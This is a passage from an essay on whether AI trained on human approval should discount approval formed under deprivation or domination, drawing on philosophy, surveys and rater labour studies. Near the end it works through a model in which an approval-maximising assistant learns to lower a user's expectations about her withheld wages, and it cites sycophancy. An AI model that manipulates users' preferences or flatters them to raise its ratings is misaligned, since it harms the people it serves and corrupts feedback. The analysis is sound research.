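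He supports the point about paid work with two studies of home industries. Zarina Bhatty (1980) studied women in Allahabad who made beedis, which are crude cigarettes. Most of them said their families treated them better because of what they earned, and Bhatty found that they had a clear sense of how much their work mattered. Maria Mies (1982) studied lace makers in Narsapur, whose work sold on the world market. Traders recruited them as housewives with a spare-time activity, and the women accepted that description and did not bargain for a just wage. The contrast suggests that women's view of their own contribution depends on how others classify the work, but it does not prove it, because the two groups differed in other ways and women who already thought well of their work may have been readier to earn.

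Surveys of attitudes to domestic violence cover far more people. In the Demographic and Health Surveys, conducted in many low- and middle-income countries, interviewers ask whether a husband is justified in hitting or beating his wife in certain situations, such as when she goes out without telling him, neglects the children or burns the food. Manju Rani, Sekhar Bonu and Nafissatou Diop-Sidibé (2004) analysed answers from seven sub-Saharan African countries between 1999 and 2001. Acceptance was widespread in all seven, and women accepted beating more often than men did. Household wealth and education were the strongest and most consistent predictors of rejecting it, among both women and men.

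One would expect this pattern if deprivation and domination led people to accept bad treatment. People subjected to the violence condone it more than those who commit it, and the poorer and less schooled condone it most. But schooling also changes what people know, whom they meet and what they think an educated interviewer wants to hear. The data come from one interview with each person, so they can't show that a particular woman would change her mind if she became richer.

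Changes over time make this evidence harder to interpret. In India's National Family Health Survey, the share of women who said a husband was justified in beating his wife for at least one of the listed reasons fell from 54% in 2005–06 to 45% in 2019–21. In *Increasing Rejection of Intimate Partner Violence* (2013), Rachael Pierotti compared successive surveys from 26 countries during the 2000s and found that women in 23 of them had become more likely to reject such violence. Rising education, urbanisation, access to media and the replacement of older women by younger ones explained less than half of the change. Rejection rose among women of all ages and social positions, and Pierotti attributes much of this to the spread of international norms.

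These attitudes changed much faster than women's material circumstances, which suggests that those circumstances alone did not produce them. Some of the women may only have learned which answer was respectable. But if most of them meant what they said, then many people who accept ill-treatment do so because of ideas they could come to reject while still poor. A feedback rating that reflected a woman's views in 2005 might therefore misrepresent her views ten years later, whatever had happened to her income.

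The wording of the survey question also matters. Vasanti put up with her husband's abuse for years, but she might not have called it "justified". Nussbaum adds that Vasanti was especially resigned to it before her husband had a vasectomy, when she thought she might still have children. Her attitude may have depended as much on what she stood to lose by leaving as on any general belief about husbands, and a yes or no answer wouldn't have recorded either.

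### Anchoring vignettes

When two people with different lives give themselves the same rating, they may feel equally well off, or they may use the scale differently. Researchers can try to separate these possibilities with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom every respondent rates on the same scale as themselves. Because everyone rates the same descriptions, differences in those ratings show differences in how people use the scale.

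Two hypothetical women, Asha and Bina, rate their own health from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Each also rates the health of a woman who gets breathless after one flight of stairs and of a woman who can walk all morning without difficulty.

| | Asha's rating | Bina's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Own health | 4 | 4 |
| Woman who gets breathless on the stairs | 2 | 4 |
| Woman who walks all morning | 5 | 5 |

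Asha and Bina give their own health the same rating, but Asha places herself between the two imaginary women, while Bina places herself level with the one who gets breathless. Bina's health is probably worse, and she uses "4" for a condition that Asha would call "2".

Gary King and colleagues (2004), who developed the method, applied it to politics in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that concerned them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had recently voted out a party that had governed for seventy years. When the researchers placed people's answers relative to the vignettes, the order reversed. Apparently, people who expected little influence had described a small amount of it as a lot.

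The method assumes that all respondents understand the vignettes in the same way and that each applies the same standard to the imaginary people as to herself. The second assumption is doubtful in just the cases that worried Sen. A woman who has learned that some good is not for women like her may think that a stranger without it is badly off but that she herself is fine. Her answers would then make it appear that she uses the scale normally and is doing well. Researchers can lessen the problem by describing people like her. If she then applies the same low standard to them and to herself, she will appear healthier than they are only if her condition really is better. But the descriptions have to match her in the right respects, which are hard to know in advance.

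Vignettes would be useful to a developer who collects stars or thumbs. Every rater could first score the same few answers, which would reveal who gives five stars to almost anything. In pairwise comparisons this leniency cancels out, because a lenient rater raises both answers and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between them. An adapted preference in Enoch's sense would affect the order in which the rater ranks the answers, and that does not cancel out. Vignettes are the better-developed correction, but they address leniency, which is the less troubling half of the problem.

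### Ratings of AI answers

Research on AI feedback has shown that ratings vary with who gives them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through an online platform. Each person rated five AI responses to prompts about gender for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The researchers used a model without safety filtering so that people would see some objectionable responses, and they drew the responses for every group from the same pool.

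Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them higher on both qualities than liberals did. People aged 51 to 60 found the responses 40.6% less helpful than younger people did. These estimates are adjusted for the other recorded traits.

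Black participants may have found the responses more sensitive because they had adapted to worse treatment. Ali and colleagues suggest a different explanation, citing earlier research in which Black Americans tended to be more alert to an AI system's emotional tone and to how it handles culture. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right. But women were stricter than men about toxicity and stereotypes, and one would expect the opposite if disadvantage made people easier to please.

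A rater's group is also a poor predictor of her individual judgments. Ali and colleagues measured how much raters within a group agreed about toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. A developer who discounted a rater because of her group's average would often be wrong about her.

The differences carried over into trained models. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points higher than models trained on conservative participants' feedback, and models trained on White participants' feedback scored 4.7 points higher than models trained on Black participants' feedback. On toxicity, female participants' feedback gave a 3.4-point advantage over male participants'. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. Its agreement with human experts was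 decent, at 85%, but its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' than to others'. The higher score therefore doesn't prove that White participants gave better feedback.

The study recorded gender, age, ethnicity, political orientation and country. Its analysis included no measure of income, class or past hardship, so it can't show whether deprivation affected anyone's ratings. Ethnicity is a poor substitute because people of the same ethnicity can be rich or poor.

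Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what the PRISM dataset's 1,500 participants in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of participants. Because participants wrote in their own words, they could ask for things that a choice between two answers would not have offered. But the replies averaged only 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what was at the top of people's minds. Someone who has never had a lawyer or a regular doctor may not think to ask for an AI system that can stand in for one. Sen's account would predict this kind of omission, which looks the same in the data as not caring.

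The participants were also English-speaking crowdworkers. That excludes most of the people Sen and Nussbaum wrote about, because taking part required literacy, English and an internet connection. A dataset can therefore span 75 countries and still contain little approval formed under severe deprivation. One of the wider surveys that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale review found that people with more education have more positive attitudes to AI. If less educated people are more sceptical of AI, a developer can't assume that they will approve of whatever an AI tells them, though the survey measured general attitudes rather than ratings of particular answers.

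Neither of these studies measured adaptation to deprivation, and no known study has measured it in ratings of AI answers. There is no published estimate of d, the extra appeal that long deprivation gives the patient answer in the wage example, and evidence from other fields is too mixed to show even whether d is positive or negative. To measure it, researchers would need at least a record of each rater's circumstances and repeated judgments of the same answers as those circumstances changed. They could, for example, ask domestic workers to compare the two answers about withheld wages before and after a free legal-aid office opened in some districts but not in others. They would also have to ask about the workers' beliefs and fears, since a worker might switch to the complaint only because it had become more likely to succeed. They would need to repeat the questions in the districts without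 an office too, because ratings can change for no evident reason.

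## Approval given under domination

The domestic worker is dominated as well as poor, because her employer can dismiss her or withhold her wages and nobody is likely to intervene. Someone with ten times her income could be in the same position. The political philosopher Philip Pettit adds that the dominated person has no control over how the other person uses this power.

### Power without interference

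One of Pettit's examples is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879). Her husband Torvald dotes on her and gives her nearly all the latitude a European woman of her time could have wished for. He forbids macaroons, but she eats them in secret. Pettit still counts her as unfree, because law and custom would let Torvald interfere whenever he liked.

A smallholder who scrapes by on her own land, with no landlord or moneylender, is deprived but not dominated. Deprivation and domination often occur together, since people without savings can't easily leave whoever pays them. But a developer who checked for only one of them would miss either the smallholder or Nora, whose income isn't low.

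In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit argues that people can't make themselves free by changing what they want or by pleasing the powerful. He borrows an image from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who pictured a person's options as doors. Berlin held that to be free to choose between two doors, you need both to be open, whichever one you want. On a view that Pettit finds in Thomas Hobbes, only the door you want has to be open. If door A is open and door B is locked, someone who wants B could then become free just by learning to want A. Berlin rejected this view because it implies that a prisoner could become free by coming to like prison, which he thought absurd.

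Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can lock either door at will. The doorkeeper means to lock door B, so you flatter him until he leaves it open. If freedom were only the absence of interference, flattering him would have made you free. Pettit finds this as absurd as the case of the contented prisoner, because you still depend on the doorkeeper's goodwill. He concludes that you are free only if the doors stay open whatever you want and whatever anyone else wants you to do.

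Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as noninterference, reply that their view can explain what is wrong with having to flatter the doorkeeper, because you lose the option of going through door B without flattering him. Their real disagreement with Pettit is about a doorkeeper who would never lock a door, however you behaved.

The domestic worker may have come to want patience because she thinks she can't complain, or she may say she approves of it to stay on good terms with her employer. On Pettit's argument, neither makes her freer, so rising approval doesn't show that anyone has less power over her. Her approval may still be accurate, just as Nora's opinion of a novel may be as good as anyone's. A developer has reason to doubt a dominated person's rating only if the power over her affects what she thinks of the answer or what she dares to report.

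### Feigned and sincere approval

In the play, Nora assures Torvald that she would never go against his wishes, although she has just been eating macaroons, which he has forbidden. If he could see her phone, she might give a macaroon recipe a thumbs-down and keep eating macaroons.

The philosopher Thomas Hill invented a character, the Deferential Wife, whose approval would be sincere. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, she buys the clothes her husband prefers and willingly moves to a new city for his job. She doesn't do this in exchange for concessions from him. She tends not to form interests of her own, and she counts the few she has as less important than his. If he disapproved of macaroons, she would give a macaroon recipe a thumbs-down and wouldn't miss eating them.

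Philosophers disagree about whether the Deferential Wife's preferences are her own. Harry Frankfurt's influential account of autonomy requires a person to identify wholeheartedly with a preference. Andrea Westlund points out that the wife seems autonomous on this account, because she has no mixed feelings about serving her husband. Susan Babbitt denies that she is autonomous, because habitual servility defines her whole sense of who she is. On either view she isn't lying, so a private rating, which would let Nora tell the truth, would not change the Deferential Wife's answer.

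Nora is doing what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he defines it as misrepresenting one's wants under perceived social pressure. People who hide their dissent make dissent look rarer than it is, which makes it riskier for the next person to speak up. Kuran also thinks feigned approval can become sincere over time. If nobody voices an objection, younger people may never think of it. Nora's daughter, having heard only her mother's assurances, could grow up to be a Deferential Wife.

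Political scientists measure falsification with list experiments. One randomly assigned group reads three harmless statements and reports only how many they agree with. The other group does the same with a sensitive statement added, such as "I support the president". If the groups average 1.6 and 2.2, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement, and hardly anyone has to reveal their own view. If 80% agreed when interviewers asked directly, about 20 points of that support was feigned.

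Timothy Frye and colleagues ran such experiments in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017). They estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten points of what people said openly. Most of the approval therefore seems to have been sincere, even under an authoritarian government. But the method is imprecise. When the researchers repeated it some years later, they found larger gaps, but also signs that people undercount when a list gets longer.

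Junyan Jiang and Dali Yang found stronger evidence of falsification in *Lying or Believing?* (2016). A national survey happened to be under way in 2006 when China's leadership purged Shanghai's party chief. After the purge, Shanghai residents expressed much more support for the government, while indirect measures of their actual support fell. The people who falsified most had access to alternative information and were vulnerable to political punishment. They weren't obviously the most deprived respondents, so a developer who looked for feigned approval only among the poor could easily miss it.

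A list experiment can estimate roughly how many people are hiding their views, but not which people. It might show that a fifth of the approval from some region was feigned without identifying which ratings to discount. It would also miss the Deferential Wife, because her approval is sincere.

### Domination as a smaller set of lives

One can also ask what kinds of life are open to a person, whether or not she is content with them. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, model this using the capability approach. The model starts with all the lives a person could achieve given her resources, her abilities and the social conditions around her. She judges each life by several goals and need not combine them into a single score. Her best achievable lives, which London and Heidari call maximal, are those for which no other achievable life is at least as good on every goal and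 better on at least one.

Suppose the domestic worker has two goals, getting her wages and keeping her job, and scores three possible lives on each.

| What happens | Wages | Job |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | 0 | 2 |
| She complains and the employer dismisses her | 3 | 0 |
| She complains and keeps her job | 3 | 2 |

If the employer couldn't retaliate, she could have the last of these lives, with both the wages and the job, which beats the other two. The threat of dismissal removes that option and leaves her with two lives, neither of which beats the other. She therefore faces an imposed trade-off between the wages and the job.

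In this model, an interaction assists someone if it improves at least one of the best lives she can achieve and leaves her an option at least as good as each of the others. It can also assist her by raising her towards or above a minimum level of basic capabilities. Effective protection against dismissal would assist the worker because she could again have both the wages and the job.

London and Heidari contrast assistance with several wrongs that shrink or worsen the set of best lives a person can achieve. The employer coerces the worker by threatening to make her worse off, and exploits her by using her labour for gain without regard to her plans. They use "domination" more broadly to mean having enough power over someone to get her to do what one wants, regardless of how this affects her goals.

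The model fits the worker better than it fits Nora or the Deferential Wife. Torvald rarely blocks Nora's options, so her best achievable lives may be much the same as they would be if he had no power over her. Pettit would still call her dominated. The Deferential Wife is harder to classify because London and Heidari treat a person's values as fixed. If she values whatever her husband values, the life he wants for her is also the best one by her standards, and his help in reaching it looks like assistance. London and Heidari do require values to be well informed and considered, so one could argue that she would want something else on reflection, but their model provides no way to determine what.

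London and Heidari's separate guarantee of basic capabilities holds whatever a person values, so it would still protect her from going hungry to please him. But a developer could not simply run this model on feedback data. London and Heidari say they do not intend it for automated checking, and a developer would need to know which lives each rater could lead.

### The employers of paid raters

Paid raters depend for their income on companies that can inspect their ratings. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work, such as labelling data and evaluating chatbots. Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on working conditions, had assessed four of these intermediaries. All scored below 5 out of 10, and only one protected workers'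 freedom of association. Silva also cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers improving Google's Gemini models lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions.

The developer can hold power over raters too, even without employing them. US workers at the intermediary Appen, who were training what became Gemini, organised and won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. A year later, Google ended its contract with Appen. Google said the reason was efficiency, and Silva's account does not prove that the rise caused the decision. But a worker who saw this might well become more cautious.

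*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by a union of Google workers (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States in 2025. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Of the respondents, 31% said a company had suspended them, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear. Most had to sign a consent form before working with disturbing content, and 11% said they would be fired if they refused, so their signatures record approval given under threat. The researchers recruited through social media and worker networks, so the survey probably over-represents people with grievances.

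Conditions vary between companies and may be improving at some. Appen and Scale AI told Silva's organisation that they now ensure at least the local minimum wage. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public preference dataset, describes fair-pay standards at Scale AI and an appeals process for bad reviews at another supplier, Translated. These accounts come from the companies and their customers. Yang's *An AI job boom?* (August 2026) still described data work as exploitative.

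In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation. They describe what they call performative alignment, in which workers in poorer countries who fear non-payment suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants". Researchers at the Lamarr Institute found that image labellers were not entirely free in their interpretations, because their jobs depended on following instructions. Fear of this kind pushes ratings towards whatever the employer seems to favour, which needn't be resignation or modest expectations. For example, a timid rater would rate assertive advice highly if the company prized it.

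Adding raters won't cancel out a pressure they all share, just as it wouldn't cancel out a shared effect of deprivation. Suppose that 40% of raters privately prefer the patient answer about the withheld wages, but half of all raters work for a company whose guidelines seem to favour it. If 90% of that half and 40% of the others choose the patient answer, it will be chosen in 65% of the ratings. The reward model will then score it about 0.6 points above the other answer, whereas the raters' private views would have put it about 0.4 points below.

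Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same statistical point about stress, which might shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They present this as a hypothesis because most public evidence of strain among these workers comes from content moderation and little from preference ranking.

When a developer wants raters to apply a written standard, as OpenAI largely did with InstructGPT, it is asking them to set their own views aside, so conforming to the standard doesn't distort the data. Fear does distort the data when the developer wants to know what the raters themselves think. Anonymity is hard to provide in that case, because a company that pays by the task and checks quality has to know who did what. It could instead pay the same for either answer, mark some questions as having no correct answer, and keep individual replies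 to those questions from supervisors. If workers believed these assurances, they would have much less reason to guess which answer the company wants, though people who have seen colleagues suspended without explanation might not believe them.

### Relatives, states and shared phones

When ChatGPT asks a user to pick between two responses, her choice probably helps train a future reward model, as *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes. Someone may be watching her screen as she chooses.

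London and Heidari describe an older adult whose relative buys a device that monitors her at home. She values her privacy more than the extra safety, but she depends on him and knows he may withdraw his help if she refuses. If he can read her feedback, she has reason to rate the device well. Paid raters can be in a similar position at home. Munir and colleagues report that some women in South Asia may do annotation work in secret, on cheap equipment, to get around the rules of their households.

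Removing a user's name from the developer's records does not protect her from a relative who reads her phone. Ratings should therefore be optional and leave no trace in the chat history. Asking her again could be dangerous if the question appeared on a shared screen. For someone under close watch, it may be safest to collect no feedback at all. That would keep distorted approval out of the data, but the developer would also not learn her views.

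States can demand records from the developer, so not storing names does help here. Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, protects people further. The phone could send the user's real choice half the time and the result of a coin flip the other half, so no single rating would prove what she thought. If 40% of users really preferred an answer, 45% of the ratings would favour it on average, and a developer who knew the rule could estimate the 40% from that. This would reduce feigned approval only among users who trusted the phone to follow the rule. Like a list experiment, it would not change what someone reports if she has sincerely accepted the government's view.

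### The AI provider

The company that provides the system also has power over its users. It chooses which answers people compare, stores their ratings and can close their accounts. London and Heidari warn that firms that control access to an essential service can extract concessions by threatening to lock people out, for example by making job seekers hand over private data to see vacancies. If the domestic worker could claim benefits only through one company's assistant, she might hesitate to criticise it. Most chatbot users can switch to a rival, which limits this power, and fear of the provider probably has little influence on their ratings today.

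If the provider couldn't link a rating to an account, the worker would have less reason to fear punishment for it. But anonymity wouldn't give her any say over which answers she compares. Suppose her employer pays for the assistant, and the provider has set it up to avoid discussing complaints against employers. The assistant shows her two versions of the advice to be patient, and she honestly prefers the kinder one. Anonymity wouldn't change that rating, because she didn't give it out of fear. Nor would anonymity help if months of using the assistant had changed what she wanted.

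## The argument for discounting, premise by premise

Approval can mislead because a person's wants have shrunk, because she is afraid, or because the system itself has changed her. Anyone who concludes that developers should give such approval less weight relies on an argument with four premises:

1. A system should follow people's approval because, and so far as, it indicates what is good for them or settles something they have the authority to decide.
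2. Deprivation and domination weaken that link.
3. Training a system on uncorrected approval entrenches the conditions that produced it.
4. Discounting the affected approval would do better than leaving it alone.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 would be enough to support the conclusion that AI trained on human approval should discount approval formed under deprivation or domination. Premise 3 makes the problem more serious, because an error that reinforces itself does more damage the longer a developer leaves it uncorrected. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but even if a group's ratings are unreliable, giving them less weight may not bring the total closer to the truth.

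### Premise 1: why follow approval at all

If approval is evidence, it makes sense to weight raters by how reliable they are. Suppose several raters judge which of two answers would serve the domestic worker better, and each is right with a known probability p. According to a standard result in the theory of group decisions, the most accurate voting rule gives each rater a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, one who does no better than a coin gets 0, and one who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.4. The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, which a shared hardship would violate, but it shows that the evidential reading can justify counting a rater's approval against an answer, not just ignoring it.

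If approval is authority, premise 2 would have to mean that deprivation takes away a person's right to decide about her own wages, which hardly anyone believes. Domination is different, because threats can invalidate consent. If she agrees to give up the wages while her employer stands over her, most people would say she hasn't validly agreed. Her agreement then has no weight, rather than reduced weight, and the obvious remedy is to ask her again when the employer has left the room.

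Discounting also has a drawback on this reading, because it gives more weight to other people's views. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes how a system's alignment can subject people to norms they don't share. In one of its examples, an AI refuses to gender an email draft as the user asked, because its alignment forbids this. Whether this is coercion depends on background conditions, but if it is, the coercer is the organisation that set the norm, and the AI is only the means. A developer who discounted deprived raters would move the system's norms towards those of better-off raters, and deprived users would be subject to those norms.

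The argument therefore works best for approval that serves as evidence, as the worker's rating does when it shapes the advice other workers receive.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that aggregated human preferences are the wrong target whoever supplies them. People say they want an accurate and honest AI, but when they compare answers they tend to reward the one that agrees with them. Misconceptions are common among comfortable people too. In surveys the paper cites, the median respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. Kazeev and Phan base their case on sycophancy and on societies that people's own values have damaged, and they don't mention deprived raters. If they are right, everyone's approval is a weaker guide than developers assume. Premise 2 then has to be comparative, since a developer can single out deprived or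 dominated raters only if their approval is a worse guide than other people's.

### Premise 2: whether deprivation weakens the link

Some writers on AI take this premise for granted, though philosophers have disputed it for years. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, holds that preferences are evidence for alignment but not its final standard, and mentions that they may be "adapted to oppressive conditions". Neuman lists this possibility alongside misinformation and framing, and doesn't argue for it there.

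Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, replies that deprived people mostly prefer better conditions already and merely lack them. The reply depends on separating preference from desire. Baber uses "desire" for something a person feels, such as a craving, and "preference" for a disposition to choose one thing over another after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. A dieter may walk past the cheese counter without any craving but still prefer cheese to vegetables, because she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight.

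Baber applies this to Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, and thinks her ranking was

better job, no frustration ≻ present job, no frustration ≻ present job, frustration

The first option wasn't available. If Jayamma had stayed angry about the wages, she would have moved from the second option to the third, so she kept calm and did as well as she could. Vasanti likewise stayed with her husband because she reasonably expected to be homeless if she left. When her family took her back, against custom, she chose to live with them.

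Baber contrasts these women with the bank employees whom robbers took hostage in Stockholm in 1973. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister by phone to let her leave with the kidnappers, and said years later that a person's values change in such a situation. The hostages didn't take the chance to escape, so their preferences really had changed. Baber thinks such changes are rare among deprived women, who usually take a better option once they believe they can get it.

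Baber also questions the surveys in which many women say a husband may be justified in beating his wife. A woman who has never encountered another code of conduct may think she is being asked what the local rules allow. If so, her yes is correct about those rules but gives no evidence of what she wants.

If Baber is right about the domestic worker, the worker's click is more accurate than premise 2 suggests. Discounting it would discard correct information about how she ranks the options she had, without adding any about the better option she lacked.

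The reply may not apply to feedback data, however, because Baber defines a preference by what a person would choose with all the relevant information, while the data records what raters chose with the information they had. Premise 2 could therefore be true of deprived people's ratings even if it is false of their preferences. The cases are also selective. Vasanti and the women of Andhra Pradesh took a better option when they received one, so we can't tell from their stories how many others would have turned it down. Baber allows that some women might prefer a code that subordinates them even if they knew the alternatives.

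In *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), Bruckner accepts that people adapt their preferences to their options but denies that this is usually a fault. He argues that many of the preferences other philosophers reject as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Suppose the domestic worker took the job because there was no other, and has since come to prefer looking after children to the office work she once wanted. She may have good reason to keep that preference, even though she formed it by adapting to her options. Bruckner distinguishes good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection, but admits that it is hard to say how much reflection this takes. People can endorse circular preferences on reflection, yet requiring them to have full information would be too demanding.

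Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018). Dorsey takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. Dorsey reasons that many adaptive preferences are harmless, so being adaptive isn't enough to make a preference problematic. Anyone who objects to the worker's preference for letting her wages go must therefore name another feature that makes it objectionable. Philosophers have mainly proposed that the preference is bad for her, that it is not autonomous, or that it came from unjust circumstances.

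Each proposal meets the same difficulty, which appears if we compare the worker with someone whose preference has the same feature but isn't adaptive:

- If the trouble is that giving up the wages is bad for her, it is just as bad for a colleague who could easily recover hers and gives them up on a whim.
- If the trouble is a lack of autonomy, a colleague whom a hypnotist has talked out of her wages lacks autonomy too, although nothing limited her options.
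- If the trouble is injustice, then a woman who avoids the inspectorate because its officers once insulted her has a preference with an unjust origin, even if it would still help her.

In each pair, the further feature explains what is wrong, and it does so equally well where nobody has adapted. Cases with adaptation but without that feature are harmless, like that of the worker who now likes looking after children, so adaptation plays no part in explaining what is wrong.

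If the argument succeeds, developers should look for the harm or the lack of autonomy in everybody's ratings instead of searching feedback for adaptation. But it doesn't fully refute premise 2, because it concerns explanation, and a developer may only need a correlation. Yellow fingers don't cause lung cancer, but they are a sign of smoking, so they give a doctor some reason to order a scan. Deprivation could be a similarly useful sign if deprived people's ratings were wrong more often than other people's. The surveys of health, satisfaction and attitudes to violence don't establish whether they are.

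Eftekhari, in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), answers Dorsey by identifying a fault that comes from adaptation itself. In one example, a driver with a long commute ranks fuel efficiency above an elegant interior when choosing a car, then learns that the efficient car is unavailable. She may sensibly buy the elegant one, but she makes a mistake if she also decides that fuel efficiency matters less than she thought, because her reason for valuing it, the long commute, hasn't changed. In the main form of the error, a person changes the content of a reason instead of its weight, as when the fox starts calling the grapes sour instead of sweet. In both forms, the person treats an option's unavailability as evidence about its qualities or how much they matter.

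Eftekhari allows that an option's unavailability can be a good reason, among others, for deciding not to pursue it. The domestic worker can reasonably stop chasing wages she can't get, but she makes a mistake if she concludes, because she can't get them, that the money was never worth much to her. This distinction explains why some adaptive preferences are irrational and others are not, which Dorsey said adaptation could not explain.

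Dorsey could reply that the fault is then bad reasoning, which also occurs without adaptation, as when someone talks down fuel efficiency to please a friend who sells the other car. Even if Eftekhari is right, this gives little support to discounting by circumstances, because rich people who fail to get a house or a promotion make the same error, and many poor people don't. Eftekhari also cites Khader's warning against assuming that women who place little value on education have internalised a sense of inferiority, since they often show a clear sense of their own worth in other comparisons. Premise 2 is most plausible for particular ratings with a particular defect, and much less plausible for everything deprived people approve of.

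### Premise 3: whether uncorrected approval entrenches deprivation

Two papers state a general version of this premise. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that we can't tell from satisfied preferences whether a system respects people's agency or shapes what they come to want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that AI could become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped induce or narrow. Ruan uses this claim as a starting point for a theory of economic value and doesn't try to establish it.

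One argument comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). In the standard mathematical model of a learning system, the system takes an action at each step, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluation. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside situation. The same action may get different scores under different values of θ, so the developer has to choose which θ to use when scoring it.

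Their main example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans for more than two steps, because his later approval outweighs his initial disapproval.

The same model can show a system lowering the domestic worker's expectations. Suppose an assistant can do one of three things each month, and she rates it as follows:

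| | While she expects her wages | Once she expects little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps her press the claim | +1 | −1 |
| Advises her to let it go | −4 | +3 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 |

If the AI advises her to let the wages go, she expects little, starting the next month. Helping with the claim restores her expectations, and saying nothing leaves them unchanged. The claim takes eight months of steady work, after which the employer pays and she rates each further month at +5.

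An assistant that plans six months ahead can earn 6 points by helping with the claim. It can earn 11 by telling her to let it go, because she is furious for one month (−4) and grateful for five (3 points each). Getting her paid would please her more, but it takes eight months. Lowering her expectations takes one, so it is the fastest way to raise her approval. The assistant can find this strategy just by searching for the sequence of actions that scores best. Nobody programmed it to do this, and it doesn't need a concept of resignation.

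The result also depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Over three months or fewer, helping with the claim scores higher, because the furious month lowers resignation's total too much. From four to twelve months, resignation scores higher. From thirteen months on, the claim does again, because the assistant now plans far enough ahead to benefit from her being paid. Carroll and colleagues find more generally that a shorter horizon can remove a reason to influence someone or hide the long-term harm of doing so, and that no choice of horizon is safe in every case. They also prove that, in a simplified setting where the person's state can change once and can't change back, a system that adds up ratings as they come will always influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and the changed person's long-run average rating would be higher than the unchanged person's could ever be.

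They then compare eight notions of alignment, each based on a different selection of evaluations. The table applies them to the worker over six months. The last column is for a colleague who already expected little before she used the assistant.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Worker who expects her wages | Colleague who expects little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Let it go | Let it go |
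| Final | The person's at the end | Let it go | Let it go |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Claim | Let it go |
| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have been without the system | Claim | Let it go |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Claim | Let it go |
| Myopic | The person's now, one step at a time | Claim | Let it go |
| Privileged | One state the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
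| ParetoUD | Every possible state, each of which must find the system at least as good as none | Silence | Silence |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks resemble the real-time notion. Standard RLHF resembles the final notion, because people judge a response after it has affected them, or the myopic notion, because training usually scores one response at a time. Under the final notion, the worker's furious month disappears from the total because her later self approves of that advice too, so resignation earns 18 points.

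Four of the notions protect the worker who still expects her wages but not her colleague, because they guard against the system's own influence and the colleague's expectations fell before the system arrived. Under the initial notion, the system would even steer the colleague back to low expectations if she began to hope, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. Retraining on fresh ratings may not help, since she may approve of low expectations again. Her case is the best support for premise 3 because it shows that a developer can prevent manipulation completely and still preserve the effects of deprivation.

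ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, avoids harm by any of the person's own standards, but in this example it permits only silence, because any mix of the two kinds of advice scores below zero for at least one of her possible selves. The constrained notion was similarly restrictive in most of their examples. They conclude that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be much use. Even a system that follows the initial notion can change people for the worse. In one of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet, and a system that served this initial wish would make him one and leave him miserable.

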